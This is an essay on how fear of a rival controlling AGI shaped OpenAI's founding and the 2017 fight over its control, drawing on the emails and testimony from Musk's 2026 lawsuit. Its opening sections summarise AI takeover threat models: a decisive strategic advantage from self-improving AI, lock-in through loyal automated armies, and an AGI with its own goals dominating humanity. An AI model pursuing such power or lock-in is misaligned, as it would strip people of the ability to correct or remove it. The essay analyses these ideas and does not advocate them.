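# Fear of a rival controlling AGI as a motive in AI company governance fights

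## What is feared, and how a company is controlled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Since 2015 a small group of founders and executives has argued that AGI could give lasting power to whoever controls it. They have also fought one another, in boardrooms and lately in court, for control of the companies trying to build it.

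Elon Musk's part in OpenAI is the best-documented case. In April 2016 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, drafted an answer to a newspaper's question about AI. He wrote that AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", and that he and others had created OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, for that reason. Seventeen months later, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit version, Musk proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he added that this would change quickly. A week after that, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that the plan left him a path to one. All of them said they feared such concentrated control, but they could not agree on who should hold the votes. The messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives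 (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and from the company's own posts.

### Why a lead might last

The parties used the term AGI loosely, which matters because some contracts depend on its definition. The strongest claims about power usually concern a later stage, superintelligence, when AI surpasses the brightest human minds in every field. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that explains how the first stage would lead to the second. According to this doctrine, once AI systems take over AI research, progress depends on how good the best AI is at improving AI, so a developer with even a small lead pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to improve its weapons, cyberattacks and industrial production until it could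 easily disarm its opponents. The paper calls this a decisive strategic advantage, which would let the leader shut down every other AI programme by threat or by force.

Lasting power requires lock-in, a state in which nobody can remove or correct whoever holds power. Rulers have so far depended on other people, who can desert or refuse orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would let a leader rely on a much smaller coalition of supporters. Regimes struggle to keep human supporters loyal forever, but people might store and copy an AI system's values unchanged, as they have done with constitutions and scriptures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a slower route, without a disarming strike, in which the owners of AI convert economic power into political power and other people's interests count for less and less in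 large decisions.

Applied to a company, the story of dominance assumes that the company builds a large lead and keeps it, that no rival is close enough to catch up or copy its work, and that the government of its country stands aside, although that government has an army and can seize a laboratory. One of Musk's own advisers gave him a reason to doubt the second assumption. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told him that others could re-implement a published advance almost immediately, though Karpathy thought that computing power was scarcer. OpenAI's founders did not take it for granted that the government would stand aside. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for Musk that ran from a nonprofit to a for-profit company to a "Government project", with question marks where the date should be. The dominance writers whom Amadori and colleagues quote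 mostly have states in mind rather than companies, and Amadori and colleagues note that even a state that won the race might not stay stable internally.

People who study AI dispute all of this. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, AI will do much of the work people now do and may concentrate wealth badly, but it will not let one actor defeat all the others by force. Believers in the extinction doctrine accept the fast timetable but deny that anybody will keep control of a superintelligence. If they are right, then as Brockman told Musk in 2018, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

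*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents these two dangers as a dilemma. An AGI with goals of its own might dominate humanity, while an AGI that faithfully served its owners would give them a degree of power with which, the paper argues, plausibly no human can be trusted. People who fear a rival controlling AGI fear the second outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a claim of human disempowerment in general must show an extensive and permanent loss of influence, with no realistic means of restoring it, and not just that machines are taking over more and more decisions. Anyone who claims that a company with a big lead would rule permanently has to meet the same standard, and a decade of enormous market power would not count as lock-in.

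### The argument from rival control

The founders did not wait for that demonstration, and one can see why: a small chance of permanent rule by the wrong person may seem worth a great deal of effort to prevent. Altman put a compact version of the reasoning to Musk on 25 May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Written out in full, the argument from rival control runs:

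1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever the speaker does.
2. Whoever controls it will have great power, perhaps permanently.
3. If the speaker stands back, the likely holder is someone worse.
4. So the speaker's organisation should build AGI first.
5. The speaker, or someone the speaker trusts, should control that organisation.

In his email, Altman argues only for "someone other than Google". Justifying personal control requires a further premise, such as that colleagues are also a danger or that a company with divided leadership would lose the race. Either premise can be true, but neither follows from a fear of Google, and people can move from arguing that a laboratory should be built to arguing that they should run it without stating the extra step.

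The rival can also be inside the company. In February 2016 Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; by September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had a similar worry about Musk. They used the danger to refuse him sole control, which is the defensive form of the argument, and did not ask for sole control themselves. In his 2016 sentence about distributed power, Musk drew another conclusion from the fear, that no single person or company should have control. So no one can tell from a party's stated fear, even a sincere one, which arrangement of votes and offices that party will ask for.

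### Shares, votes and seats

In an ordinary company, each share gives its owner a claim on the profits (equity) and a vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive hires people, spends money and runs the company from day to day. With one vote per share, whoever owns most of the shares chooses the board.

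Founders who want to raise money without losing control of the company can issue two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. In a company with 100 shares, for example, the founder might hold 20 shares with ten votes each, and outside investors 80 shares with one vote each. The founder then has 20% of the shares but 200 of the 280 votes, or about 71%. If the company sells another 100 one-vote shares to investors, the founder's stake falls to 10% of the equity, but the founder still has 200 of the 380 votes, or about 53%. The founder therefore keeps voting control, which means having enough shareholder votes to choose the board, regardless of the founder's share of the profits.

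Shareholder votes matter, however, only as far as they decide who sits on the board, and a company's rules can allocate board seats separately from shares. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison to OpenAI, understood Musk to be proposing that the board hold all power and that he always have three seats or a quarter of the seats, whichever was more. She asked Brockman, "So what power does having a certain % of shares have?" He replied that Musk had seemed fairly immovable on owning between 50 and 60 per cent.

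The chief executive's job is itself a source of power, because whoever holds it commands the staff and knows what is going on. On paper, the board can always remove the chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, as SAN recalled in *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

A blocking right is the power to stop a decision but not to direct the company. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule alone would not give anyone the power to decide what the laboratory should build instead.

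Musk's plan of 13 September 2017, also in *OpenAI Email Archives*, included a much stronger blocking right. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree before anyone could join the board or be removed from it, so any two directors on Musk's planned sixteen-seat board could block a change. Musk expected to appoint four directors, which he called a 25% influence and his minimum. Four votes would be too few to pass an ordinary resolution, which needed nine, but more than enough to block changes in membership. Read literally, the rule would have let him veto the new directors who were meant to dilute his initial control. Musk thought this hardly mattered in practice, since in his experience a single board vote was almost never pivotal. He may have been right about ordinary boards, but someone already in control, unlike a minority, can use a blocking right to stay there.

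Two other arrangements are meant to tie a company to a purpose. One is nonprofit control, in which a charity's board appoints or can remove the directors of a profit-making company. A charity has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of its votes, and its directors often choose one another. Under Altman's 2015 plan, for example, he, Musk and Sutskever were to elect two outsiders to the board. Whoever has a majority on the charity's board controls both the charity and the company beneath it. SAN cites the chocolate maker Hershey, controlled by a charitable trust, as an older example.

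A public benefit corporation is a profit-making company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the interests of shareholders. (The founders' emails and notes call it a "B-corp".) It had appeal in 2017 because Sutskever disliked the idea of pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary corporation, a "C-corp", which he considered in some sense "not beholden" to the mission. But the duty to weigh a public purpose does not change who holds the votes. The founder with 71% of the votes would elect the directors of a public benefit corporation just as he would those of any other company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation under a controlling nonprofit, which held equity then worth about $130 billion.

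### Reading the record

Outsiders seldom learn how founders divide power among themselves, but they can here because Musk sued OpenAI. The trial in spring 2026 put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes into evidence (Gold and Delouya 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Nearly all of this material became public through people who were trying to win a case.

The emails are the best evidence because people wrote them at the time, mostly for one another. But the writers were also negotiating, and wrote to persuade. Much of the bargaining took place by phone or in person and left only traces, and parts of the surviving record are redacted. The emails were also released selectively from early on. Fortune (2024) reported that within days of Musk's suit in early 2024, OpenAI published some of his emails to show that he had backed its plans to become a for-profit business.

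In a post of January 2026, OpenAI complained of cherry-picking, and on one passage the complaint seems fair. Musk's lawyers had quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but in the call notes the sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The post is also selective. It adds coloured highlights and a running commentary, and some of its most damaging claims appear only in the commentary, including the claim that Musk spoke of his children controlling AGI when the talk turned to succession. Altman later testified to much the same thing, according to Axios in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, so the claim has now been made under oath, but it still comes from Musk's opponents. Another OpenAI page, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, offers readers the facts to examine for themselves, then attributes Musk's conduct to jealousy in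 the next sentence.

Trial testimony is subject to cross-examination, unlike posts, but witnesses speak years after the event and with a great deal at stake. Musk presented himself to the court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, while Altman said that Musk had wanted to profit from the company and control it. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Altman's former colleagues to attack his honesty, and Altman said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

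An advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted the finding. OpenAI's lawyer said this confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk replied, in a post that CBS News quoted in *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, that nobody had ruled on the merits and that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He is right that nobody ruled on the merits, so the verdict supports neither his accusation nor the lawyer's.

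Private notes are less polished than posts, so nobody can be sure what they amount to. Brockman kept a journal through the 2017 talks, and The Next Web observed that a jury might read it as private ambition or as premeditated deception. People writing privately may try out positions that they soon drop. Journalists who report on such notes also select from what they have seen. The most trustworthy lines are probably those that embarrass the side that wrote them, such as Musk's request for initial control, or Brockman's November 2017 entry about Musk, which OpenAI itself published: "the true answer is that we want him out."

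## OpenAI is founded to keep AGI out of Google's hands, 2013 to 2016

### The contest for DeepMind

Musk's fear of a rival began with DeepMind, a company he had helped to fund. Demis Hassabis, a video-game designer and AI researcher, co-founded it in 2010 to build computers that could learn to think as people do. He met Musk at a conference in 2012. Musk's biographer recounts in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) that Musk described his rockets as a way to preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed, and that Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

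A few weeks later Musk told his friend Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, about DeepMind. According to *Book review*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, Musk's bragging about his investment may have helped prompt Google to buy the company. When Musk heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013, he and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Musk told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry."

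Google announced its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Fortune (2023) gives the price as $500 million, while Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* gives a range of $400 million to $650 million. Business Insider reported that Musk's bid never reached DeepMind's board. According to *Book review*, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He also turned down a higher offer from Facebook because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to recognize that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

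The reviewer found conflicting accounts of whether DeepMind would have been freer under Musk, and nobody describes any limit that Musk offered to place on his own power over the company. Mallaby concludes that Musk was still bitter a year after the failed bid, and that if he could not be the one to build AI, he wanted nobody to build it. This is a historian's interpretation of Musk's motives, but the known facts fit it about as well as they fit the view that he was trying to rescue DeepMind for the public's benefit.

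### What Musk feared about Page

Musk's explanation is that Page did not care whether humanity survived. In Isaacson's account, the two argued at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that AI systems without safeguards might replace people. Page asked why that would matter. He said it would simply be the next stage of evolution, and that a machine's consciousness might be as valuable as a person's. He called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

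Musk gave the jury a starker version in 2026. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reported the same day's testimony but placed the conversation in 2015 and said Page had predicted a utopia. A quarrel in 2015 cannot explain why Musk tried to stop a sale in 2013, but the accounts may not conflict, since Isaacson writes that Musk raised the subject with Page almost obsessively over many late nights.

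None of these accounts includes a reply from Page. The nearest thing is a remark he made at a TED event, which Fortune quoted, calling Musk's wish to go to Mars and "back up humanity" a worthy goal. This suggests that Page was not indifferent to human survival, though he may just have been polite about a friend's company. He may have held the milder view that digital minds could matter as much as human ones. Many philosophers would take that view seriously, and it does not imply that human extinction would be acceptable.

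If Musk reported Page's views accurately, there was good reason to worry about Page controlling AGI. But Musk told Hassabis only that Page should not have control, without saying who should.

Musk also tried milder remedies than buying the company. After the purchase, Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, with Page, Hassabis, Google's chair Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman among those present. Musk concluded it was worthless. In May 2015 he met President Obama alone, explained the risk and suggested regulation. Musk told Isaacson that "Obama got it," but he came away thinking the president would not act. These efforts are some of the better evidence that his fear was sincere, because neither would have given him an AI laboratory.

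Hassabis remembered the council differently. According to Mallaby, he recalled inviting Musk and Hoffman in good faith, only for them to use what they heard about DeepMind's plans to "double-cross him" by backing a competitor.

### Five people to decide

On 25 May 2015, the same month Musk met Obama, Altman emailed Musk that he hoped someone other than Google would reach AGI first. Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in young companies, and asked whether it should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and the people who built it would earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

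On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, to which Musk replied "Agree on all" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Microsoft's Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

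The plan was for everyone to benefit and for five rich men from the American technology industry to make the hard decisions. Those aims are compatible in principle, since the trustees of any charity also decide on behalf of people who never elected them. The plan also had some sensible protections. Whoever ran the research team would probably not sit on the governing board, the researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, and five people would be harder to corrupt than one.

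But ordinary trustees answer to laws and courts more powerful than they are. If AGI would give its holder the power that the founders feared, the five would have had that power when people disagreed about what was good for the world. Altman did not explain who could remove them, how they would choose successors or what would happen if they split three to two. His email was short and came early in the project, and he might have worked this out later. Even so, two people who were worried about concentrated power agreed within a day on a very small group that included both of them.

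They were also in no hurry to invite outside constraints. Altman had been preparing a public letter on regulation, and in the same email he proposed releasing it only once the laboratory was under way, with a message about the constraints the world needed. He had promised in May to "aggressively support all regulation", and he may have wanted to wait because he expected the letter to carry more weight coming from people who were building AI.

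By November the five had shrunk to a planned board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Musk objected that the laboratory should be independent of YC, and that paying people a nonprofit salary plus YC stock muddied their incentives. He wrote that it would "probably" be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to show that Musk had questioned the nonprofit from the start. The email supports that, although Musk made the suggestion in passing and accepted the nonprofit when the others went ahead.

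In 2015, Musk seemed to find a company with shareholders acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with his court testimony eleven years later. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI, his own AI company, is for-profit. In 2013 he had objected to Larry Page controlling AI, but a general objection to profit is hard to find in what he wrote at the time.

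Musk had influence over OpenAI beyond anything in its bylaws because the lab relied on him to fill any gap in its budget. When Brockman drafted the launch announcement with a figure of $100 million, Musk said this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He donated at least $38 million, according to Roytburg.

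### The promise of spread power

Three days before OpenAI's launch on 11 December 2015, Musk and Altman traded drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Musk wanted to spread AI technology "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be "overly concentrated" and would evolve toward the future "desired by the sum of humanity". An hour later Altman sent back a tighter version, which kept the reference to individual wills and said that AI should not "be concentrated in the hands of the few". He dropped the phrase about the sum of humanity, the only hint of whose wishes should count when people disagree.

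The founders wrote the launch text partly for recruits. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," Musk told Altman. In November, Brockman had written that he hoped to make the conversation about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company" and added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. The founders may have believed the message, but the text was mainly meant for hiring, which is a reason for caution in reading it as a statement of what they would do with AGI.

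Isaacson reports that Musk and Altman discussed over dinner whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems that big corporations controlled or with many independent ones. They settled on many, because competing systems could check one another. Brockman gave *Wired*'s fact checker a similar answer in March 2016, saying that many agents with about the same capabilities could "keep any one bad actor in check".

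"About the same capabilities" is a large assumption. Altman's plan in June was to build the first general AI, and whoever did that would, for a time, be the only one to have it. If rivals soon built similar systems, capabilities would even out again. But if AI can speed up its own improvement, as believers in a decisive lead expect, they would even out only if the first laboratory deliberately gave its advantage away, and the founders had no mechanism that would oblige them to do so.

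### The quarrel over openness

The most direct way to share AI was to publish everything, and the founders praised that approach in interviews during OpenAI's first weeks. On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email that congratulated him on landing a rocket, then argued that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem". The sender said there were good arguments that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. The sender's name is redacted in the released copy, but Digitpatrox identifies him as Hassabis.

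He attached a link to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, posted six days after OpenAI's launch. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarised the essay's argument for them. It considers a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from modest to overwhelming ability, in a world where safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If OpenAI has published all its methods, someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware can skip the safety work and make the jump first, leaving nobody time to use a rival system as a check. The dinner-table argument for many AIs holds only if the takeoff is slow or making AI safe adds little difficulty.

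Hassabis had a stake in the matter, since OpenAI's openness was attracting researchers he wanted. Some months later Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff had been in touch because they feared OpenAI would "build a public narrative that it's wrong to have any closed-source AI". Still, Sutskever largely conceded Hassabis's point. He replied that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

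Brockman told *Wired* much the same in March, in gentler words. He said OpenAI would share its research for now, but might later withhold a potentially dangerous technology while still sharing the benefits. The founders therefore made their reservation at least partly public, but they did not tell the magazine how useful openness was for hiring.

Sutskever's answer addresses Alexander's worry but makes the governance problem worse. A laboratory that publishes freely while its work is harmless and becomes closed as it approaches AGI will hold the technology alone when control matters most. The public would then depend on the laboratory's directors to share the benefits. Musk, who had agreed to this approach, testified in 2026 that he had set out to create "an open-source nonprofit" as the opposite of Google.

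### "One mind to rule the world"

That February, Brockman wrote to Musk about pay. OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, with a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus, and Google, Facebook and Apple were paying some researchers far more. Musk told him to offer more. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, and if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

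The phrase about DeepMind's philosophy has some basis. Mallaby writes that Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means a single decision-maker at the top of the world that no rival can challenge. In practice, Hassabis seems to have pictured a single project in which an elite group of scientists would work on safe superintelligence in seclusion, without pressure from competitors. Someone who distrusted Hassabis or Google could reasonably find that alarming, because someone would have to lead the project and it would have belonged to Page's company.

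Musk's phrase goes well beyond that, since someone can want to avoid a race without wanting to rule. Altman had used the same Manhattan Project comparison for his own laboratory nine months earlier. It is also unclear whose mind Musk meant. Three days before, he had written of the chance that DeepMind would create "a deep mind", so he may have been thinking of one dominant machine rather than Hassabis. Hassabis also did not behave much like someone seeking personal rule. He gave up a good deal of control when he sold DeepMind to Google, and he and his colleagues later pressed Google for a board to oversee ethics and safety.

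Some of Musk's case against Hassabis was flimsy. Mallaby reports that Musk called him an evil genius because he had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Brockman testified that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis, and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at an early dinner was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant when he testified, but Musk's emails support his account of the fixation.

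Musk's estimate of how close DeepMind was to success is also poor evidence of the danger. On 19 February he guessed that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and in the same email he explained that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is a reasonable habit in business, but it encourages exaggerated estimates. Sutskever, who knew the research far better, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

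### Counterweight or starting gun

In 2015 Google was far ahead. Musk testified that it had all the money, computers and talent, with nothing to counterbalance it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no reason to help Musk, who was suing Microsoft too. Yet when a lawyer asked him in September 2025 whether Google had been by far the dominant player in machine learning around 2015, he answered, "I would say so, yeah" (PC Gamer, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*). A well-funded second laboratory was a sensible response if the danger was that one company would reach AGI alone.

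Mallaby writes that for believers in the single project, OpenAI's founding "represented the Fall". A second laboratory does little for someone who mainly fears that hurried people will build an AI they cannot control. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work, but two that are nearly level have to agree to stop, and each must trust the other to do so.

The founders competed with Google for researchers from the start. Just before the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and asked to raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". He had recruited Sutskever from Google after Sutskever changed his mind several times, and in his deposition he called him the most crucial recruit. Musk said that this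 hire ended his friendship with Page, which had apparently survived their argument about human extinction.

Defenders of the founding can answer that a race was coming anyway. Facebook had bid for DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and other rich companies could see what the technology was worth. Mallaby leans toward this view, but his reviewer is not convinced and points out that much of the book traces the race to Altman and Musk. Later events give the reviewer's doubts some support. *Book review* reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much scale alone would improve AI systems, and fell behind for a while as a result. It also says that, after years in which AI companies had been fairly cautious about releases, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months later.

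OpenAI probably did bring the race forward, though nobody can say by how many years. Whether it also made the world more dangerous depends on what Google would have done with an unchallenged lead, and the evidence on that is thin. Mallaby's account of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, around 2017 suggests that he did not grasp AI's potential as well as Page did, which does not fit well with the fear that Google was rushing toward world domination. But a monopolist could still end up controlling AGI even if it moved slowly, and Musk could not have known in 2015 how slowly Google would move.

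According to Digitpatrox, roughly a year after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-chip company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. He told them that setting up OpenAI as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because the "sense of urgency is not as high".

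## The 2017 negotiation over who would control OpenAI

### Why donations looked too small

By the summer of 2017 a shortage of computers had given OpenAI's researchers a more concrete reason than lack of urgency to doubt the nonprofit. On 12 June Sutskever explained the problem to Musk in an update that OpenAI later published. Previously, he wrote, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but could not speed up any single one, so a university group could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to run one experiment on hundreds of processors, and Sutskever thought this had made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times as large. He asked for ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, within two months.

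A month later he estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory besides DeepMind, had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $6 million to run over the next year. Donors could cover that, but Sutskever expected spending to rise exponentially and believed that AGI would ultimately require up to $10 billion of hardware. Although the founders had set up OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, he now wanted it to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from a start-up called Cerebras, which he thought would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

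On 13 July a conversation with Musk about merging with Cerebras turned to OpenAI's structure. Brockman told Zilis that night that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later Musk sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. He did not explain why a company could protect its work from the Chinese government better than a nonprofit could. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota. Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" and asked to meet the next day.

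OpenAI needed money, but less urgently than the talk of billions suggests. In November Brockman wrote that the laboratory would need at most $150 million for 2018 and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", according to notes OpenAI has published. So the founders had some time to turn down terms they disliked and look for money elsewhere.

### An "ironclad agreement"

Brockman and Sutskever spoke to Zilis over a weekend, about two weeks into the talks. Just after midnight on 28 August, she sent Musk seven unanswered questions with the pair's comments, adding that she was not advocating any of it. The questions and comments appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

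The two asked whether Musk required absolute control even at the start, or whether he would accept an override if everyone else disagreed with him, including a broader board and not only his three co-founders. The point Zilis marked as *the* non-negotiable was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if they created it. Power over the company had to be spread after the first two or three years, whatever had happened to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever by then.

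Brockman and Sutskever also wanted Musk's control to match the time he put in, because they feared that someone with a lot of control and little time to learn the facts would make bad decisions. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week would be enough to earn him "near full control". Brockman leaned toward an equal split of equity, which Zilis told him she thought was wrong. She guessed that he and Sutskever would settle for stakes a little above a tenth of Musk's.

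These were generous terms, since Brockman and Sutskever were willing to give Musk almost sole control of the company for a while, provided he could not keep it until AGI arrived. In July, Sutskever had forecast that computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. Two or three years of control by Musk would have ended well before then. They needed a way to ensure that it ended, because Musk could break a promise to give it up.

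Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage the pair to go and start a company. He had seven questions to consider, so he may have been annoyed by the haggling over hours or shares rather than by the limit on his control. He was negotiating again within days.

### Majority equity and the top job

Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had early on asked for 90% of the equity to start with, according to CP24's *Musk wanted 90% of OpenAI, Altman says in high-stakes trial* (2026). By 4 September, the figure in Brockman's and Zilis's messages was 50 to 60%. The two published copies disagree about which of them wrote it, and OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis. If Altman remembered correctly, Musk had reduced his demand substantially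 but still wanted a majority.

Musk defended his bid for control to the jury as an ordinary investor would, saying that if he was providing almost all the money for a for-profit company, "it seems like initial control would make sense" (Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026)). Altman agreed in part, testifying that Musk was proposing to put in a lot of money and had a valuable name. But he said he had wanted to stand up for Brockman and Sutskever, whose work Musk's proposed split did not reflect (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

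OpenAI says Musk privately told his co-founders that he needed and deserved a majority, that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he needed full control because he had been burned before when he lacked it. Altman said at the trial that Musk also wanted control because he was generally unwilling to trust others with important decisions and had a rule of joining only ventures that he controlled (Quartz). These accounts come from Musk's opponents, but if they are even roughly accurate, he cited Google and Hassabis to explain why OpenAI needed so much money, not to justify his personal control. He asked to lead OpenAI for reasons that a founder of almost any company might give.

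The talks seemed to go well in early September. On one call Musk said the new company would be his top priority, and he offered to work out the details of a public benefit corporation himself. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered one on 15 September under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk testified in 2026 that the discussions had been "brainstorming" and that the company turned out not to be needed. Registering a company costs little, so it does not prove that the founders had a deal, but it shows that Musk had gone beyond discussing ideas.

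### The arithmetic of the board

In an email to Sutskever on 13 September, Musk described the board he wanted. Holders of common stock would elect three directors, who in practice would be Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Investors in the first funding round, in which Musk would hold a supermajority, would appoint four. He did not expect to fill those seats immediately, but the right to fill them was enough to give him the "initial control" he mentioned. The board would then grow to about twelve members as new investors and independent directors joined, or to about sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

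| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Votes needed for an ordinary decision | Consents needed to add or remove a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 (57%) | 4 | 6 |
| 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 | 11 |
| 16 | 4 (25%) | 9 | 15 |

Musk's all-but-one rule for new directors would have let him keep his majority permanently. On a board of seven, six directors had to agree to add another, so any two of his four appointees could have blocked any new director. Without that veto, he would have lost his majority when an eighth director joined, because four votes out of eight can stop a decision but not pass one, and a ninth would have put him in the minority.

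That is an inference from the wording of the email, since Musk did not say he would use the rule this way. He wrote that he was "super tired" and that the plan was approximately right, and lawyers would surely have rewritten it. The rule also protected the founders. Any two of them could have kept an ally of Musk's off the board, and if the rule on removal covered their own seats, two of them could have blocked the third's removal. But a deadlock would have left the board at seven, with Musk in charge.

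Two better arguments support Musk. First, OpenAI needed billions, and investors who supply that much usually ask for board seats. Had he turned them all away, the company he controlled would have had no money for computers. Second, he calculated that on a board of sixteen, he and the three founders would have only seven votes between them, and added that if everyone else they had invited was truly against them, "we should probably lose". He had no need to write that if he was scheming for permanent control. But investors still had to be acceptable to him, and directors who owed their seats to his approval might have reduced his share of the votes more than his influence. A fixed date for the board to reach twelve members, with outsiders choosing some of them, would have answered this worry, but his email included neither.

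At the trial, Musk said that his majority would have shrunk as OpenAI took on shareholders, and compared it with his stake in Tesla, which fell from a majority to about 15% (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*). OpenAI replied that he had given no assurances. The comparison with Tesla does not quite fit, because his four seats came from a right to appoint directors that belonged to the first round of investors, and selling new shares to other people would not by itself have taken a seat away. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) made the plan sound more modest than it was by describing it as four seats on a board of twelve. It left out the stage at which he would have had four of seven, which Musk himself told the jury about.

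### "Honest Thoughts"

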